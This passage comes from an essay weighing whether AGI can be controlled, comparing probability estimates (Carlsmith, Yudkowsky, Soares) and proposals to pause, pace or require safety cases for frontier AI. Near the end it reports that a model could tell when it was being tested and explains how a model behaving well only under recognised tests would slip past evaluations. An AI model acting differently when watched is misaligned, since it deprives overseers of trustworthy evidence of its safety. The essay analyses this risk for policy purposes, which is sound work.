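Suppose that the first decade passes without a solution. Ann has to consider two explanations: there was nothing to find (0.6), or there was and people missed it (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). Her new credence that the problem is solvable is

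0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25

and her forecast for the second decade is half of that, 12.5 per cent. After five failed decades she would give solvability only 2 per cent. Ben's credence stays at 100 per cent, and he still forecasts 20 per cent for the next decade.

So Ben would give up much more than Ann for extra time to find a solution. Delaying AGI for fifty years instead of ten would raise the chance of having a solution in time by 47 percentage points on Ben's estimate and by 19 on Ann's. Ann may want the longer delay just as much, but mainly for the extra years without AGI.

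How far Ann should change her mind depends on how hard people tried. If they tried so little that they had only a 10 per cent chance of finding an existing solution, a decade of failure should lower her credence that one exists from 40 per cent to 37.5. This is why carelessness in the incidents of 2026 matters so much to how we interpret them.

This description of Ben is too simple, because a person can be sure that a problem is solvable but unsure how hard it is. Suppose he thought the chance of success per decade was equally likely to be 35 or 5 per cent, which still averages 20. A failed decade would make the lower figure more likely, and his forecast for the next decade would fall to 17 per cent. After several more failures, his forecast for the coming decade might be as low as Ann's, though he would still expect people to succeed eventually.

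### Multiplying many premises

Carlsmith (2022) made the most detailed attempt to estimate AI risk in steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He gave a probability to each of six premises about the world by 2070, assuming the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI that plans and understands its situation, at an affordable cost | 65% |
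| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building it so that it doesn't seek power is much harder than building a flawed version that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some flawed systems seek power and do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of the premises' probabilities is about 5 per cent, though Carlsmith soon raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. None of the premises requires control to be impossible. The third comes closest, but it only compares the difficulty of two tasks.

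Yudkowsky thinks estimates of this form tend to be too low, and he calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His standard example is from August 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. A 50 per cent chance at each stage gives an overall chance of about 2 per cent, but Trump won the nomination.

Part of the trouble is that people judge the later steps without supposing that the earlier ones have happened. A candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance of surviving the fifth is better. The same problem can affect estimates of control. Suppose control needs a method that works, companies that use it and governments that enforce it, and each has a 60 per cent chance. Multiplying these gives a 22 per cent chance of getting all three. But suppose the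 world is equally likely to turn out competent, giving each a 90 per cent chance, or incompetent, giving each a 30 per cent chance. Each still has a 60 per cent chance overall, but the chance of getting all three is 38 per cent.

People are also reluctant to call anything 98 per cent likely, and a little caution at each step has a large effect when the probabilities are multiplied. Ten steps at 90 per cent each give a total of 35 per cent, while ten at 98 per cent give 82 per cent. The number of steps is also partly the author's choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same ground as Carlsmith with a different set of claims, including that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Adding a step like this at 80 per cent lowers the total by a fifth, unless the author raises the other probabilities to compensate.

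Yudkowsky's last criticism is that a chain covers only one route to its conclusion. Carlsmith himself says that his report is specifically about power-seeking and that there are many other reasons to worry about AI.

Nate Soares took up this last point in a 2022 essay, arguing that ruin is disjunctive, meaning that many things must go right for people to survive and a failure in any one of them is enough for disaster. If six things must go right and each has an 80 per cent chance, people have a 26 per cent chance of surviving. Multiplying probabilities gave Carlsmith a low risk of catastrophe, but here it gives a high one.

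Soares's version can go wrong for the same reasons as Carlsmith's. A pessimist can make success look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps, even though many of those steps will go right together if the world turns out to be competent. A useful check is to calculate the chance of catastrophe both ways. Someone who accepts a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe from one list and a 26 per cent chance of avoiding it from the other has inconsistent estimates, and needs to find out which steps they got wrong.

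### When poor odds are reason enough to wait

A decision to restrain AI doesn't have to wait for agreement on these probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it needs to be before people should act to prevent it. For a delay, the comparison is between what the delay costs and how far it reduces the risk. Waiting is better if

reduction in the chance of losing control × cost of losing control > cost of waiting

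Suppose losing control would be a thousand times as bad as going without AGI's benefits for a year. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of losing control by more than a tenth of a percentage point. At Ben's rate of progress, the first year would lower it by about two percentage points.

Waiting does real harm. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A ratio of a thousand to one may still be cautious if the loss is everyone alive and all later generations.

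If control is impossible, waiting can't improve the odds, so the left-hand side of the inequality is zero. That doesn't justify going ahead, because people would lose control of whatever they built. They would have to compare building AGI with never building it, and the case for never building it would be stronger than it is for Ben. Poor odds are therefore enough to justify holding back, whether or not control is impossible, if a failure would be permanent and people can wait.

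One objection is that this reasoning would forbid almost everything, because someone can always describe a disaster so large that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the benefits. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities people give for AI disasters are far from tiny. It responds to the complaint that these probabilities are guesses by pointing out that risk managers regularly have to rely on experts' rough judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a fair answer to someone who wants to ignore the risk, but it is less useful for deciding whether to delay by a few months, because the delay may change the risk by less than the margin of error in the guesses.

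The condition that people can wait often fails for a company acting alone. Suppose a careful company would have a 60 per cent chance of keeping control of AGI, its rival would have a 30 per cent chance, and each is equally likely to get there first. The overall chance of control is 45 per cent, and it falls to 30 if the careful company drops out. But if competition makes both companies hurry, and lowers each one's chance of control by 20 points while the race lasts, the overall chance is only 25 per cent, and dropping out raises it to 30. If control is impossible, the chance is zero in every case, and dropping out makes nobody less safe.

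Two bloggers disagree largely about this. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes a campaign for companies and their staff to stop unilaterally. Alexander thinks the campaign will weaken the careful companies if no global pause comes, and that it makes sense only if one assumes, for example, that alignment is "highly doomed". Mowshowitz thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to keep building something that might kill everyone. He also thinks that people who quit and raise the alarm influence others, which the example of the two companies leaves out. If one company's withdrawal made the other much more likely to stop, dropping out could be right even for a company with fairly good odds.

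### What three proposals take for granted

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which more than 70,000 people have since signed. The signatories want nobody to develop superintelligence before scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports it (quoted in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*).

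Ann and Ben could both sign this statement, because they don't have to agree beforehand on whether the ban will end with a solution or last forever. But it rests on the assumptions that governments can enforce a ban for as long as it takes and that researchers can learn enough about controlling AGI without building it.

The condition for lifting it is demanding because scientists must agree that superintelligence *will* be developed controllably, which is a forecast about everyone who might build one. A consensus that it *could* be would address only whether control is possible. The statement also doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk. Someone with Yampolskiy's standard would never agree that the condition had been met, while someone who accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk might agree quite early. A scientific consensus can also be wrong, as the one about hidden variables was.

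In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that companies slow AI development without halting it. He wants outside evaluators embedded in each company, then common limits on the pace of progress in democratic countries, then an international agreement. If this gained even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities, and researchers used the time well, he thinks they could greatly reduce the risk. He rejects the idea that companies should have paused in 2023, because he thinks the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

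This assumes that control is possible and that people are close to achieving it. If "greatly reduce" means halving the chance of failure in two years, researchers would need about a 29 per cent chance of success each year. Ben's 20 per cent per decade is about 2 per cent a year, and at that rate halving the chance of failure would take 31 years.

People who disagree about whether control is possible may still agree that a short delay is worthwhile. If the chance of finding a solution is spread evenly over each decade, two more years at the start raise the chance of finding one by about five percentage points on Ann's estimates and four on Ben's. They disagree only about longer delays.

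Amodei states the assumption in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He rejects the view that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He accepts that the risks can never be zero but thinks the right choices can make them very small. He believes that people can build AI safely and adds, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". His policy therefore depends on the means claim being false, and it would help to know what evidence would change his mind.

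Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei mostly asserts this instead of arguing for it. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees about the rate. He doesn't claim that control is impossible, but he thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. Because the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international agreement.

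Lifland and his colleagues also estimated how much time Amodei's specific measures would gain. One is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a more capable new model to improve later ones. They expect this to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which would delay AI research automation by about two weeks and office work automation by about four if it continued throughout. Both estimates are very uncertain, but they fall well short of the year or two Amodei wants, so most of that time would have to come from coordination between companies and countries.

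The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says Amodei offers to slow down a little when he should stop the car. Driving slowly helps if the driver can see the edge in time to brake, so the comparison favours stopping only if there is no usable warning before people lose control of AI. The incidents of 2026 were warnings of a sort. But Häggström is right that a driver who doesn't know how far he can see can't choose a safe speed.

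**Safety cases.** A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposed requiring companies to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an ideal to work towards and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in other industries. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they don't cover model deployment.

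The proposal assumes that people can establish whether a given system is safe enough, so it depends on the verification claim being false at whatever standard the company sets. If nobody could ever make a sound case that an AGI was safe enough, a strict rule would amount to a permanent ban on training one, while a looser rule would let companies go ahead on weak evidence.

The method of Ord and colleagues applies to safety cases as much as to proofs of impossibility. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is one in a million if a safety case is sound and 5 per cent if it is unsound, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it is unsound. The overall risk is then about one in 2,000. Reducing the one-in-a-million figure to one in a billion would barely change that risk, but a second safety case that reached the same conclusion from independent evidence could reduce it a great deal.

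*AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety cases* argues that good odds of safety are also much easier to reach than strong evidence of safety. Someone might be 80 per cent confident that an AI isn't plotting against its developers and still have no good way to find out. Suppose a company is 80 per cent confident that a model is safe and wants to reduce the risk to 0.25 per cent, a level the essay considers. It needs evidence that is about 100 times as likely to turn up if the model is safe as if it isn't. A test would provide this if every safe model passed it and only one in a hundred unsafe models did.

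Few tests of AI are that good. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that researchers found OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. An unsafe model that recognised the decisive test half the time, and behaved well whenever it did, would pass at least half the time. A clean result would then lower the risk only from 20 per cent to 11 per cent. More tests would lower it further, unless the model recognised them all by the same clue.

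The most important part of any such rule is therefore what a company must do when it can't make its case. Rodriguez reports that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it says that it has introduced safety cases and that its requirements now slow its releases. Slower releases are a real sacrifice for the company, but it still judges its own cases, subject to oversight by a committee of its foundation's board.

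Lifland would rather cap the computing power companies can use for AI research than block models until their safety improves. He thinks contested judgements about which models to block are unavoidable because people know so little about how to assess the risk, but he would still give governments the power to make them. A cap works even if the verification claim is true, because inspectors have to measure computing power, not a model's intentions. However, it slows both safe and unsafe research.

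Governments can also prepare to slow AI down without deciding yet whether to do it. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan recommend steps that the United States could take now and would have little reason to regret if the risks turned out to be overblown. This recommendation assumes very little about whether AGI can be controlled, but it does assume that there will be time to use the preparations once the danger is clear, which Häggström doubts.

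### A form for stating the argument

Many of these disagreements would be shorter if people filled in the same seven items whenever they claimed that AGI can or can't be controlled. Here are three of the claims in that form. The entries on what would refute the second and third are suggestions, included because a claim of this kind needs some test that people can survive.

| | Yampolskiy | Yudkowsky and Soares | Amodei |
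|---|---|---|---|
| System | Any superintelligence | Any superintelligence built with methods like today's | Powerful AI from the leading companies |
| Kind of control | Safe, useful and under human control | Enough to keep it from killing everyone | Enough to prevent misuse and loss of control |
| Tolerance | No failures | No fatal failure | A very small risk |
| Agents and means | Anyone, by any means | Any group, with roughly present techniques and understanding | Companies and governments that take more time and accept outside checks |
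| Date | Ever | While methods and understanding stay roughly as they are | After an extra year or two |
| Strength of "can" or "cannot" | Impossible in principle | Beyond present technology | Achievable with the right choices |
| What would refute it | A proof that a safe design exists | Good evidence that present methods give AIs the intended goals, even at much higher capability | Two years of slower progress in which serious misbehaviour becomes no rarer |

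Yampolskiy and Amodei directly disagree about whether to build advanced AI, but their claims about control could both be true because they use different tolerances.
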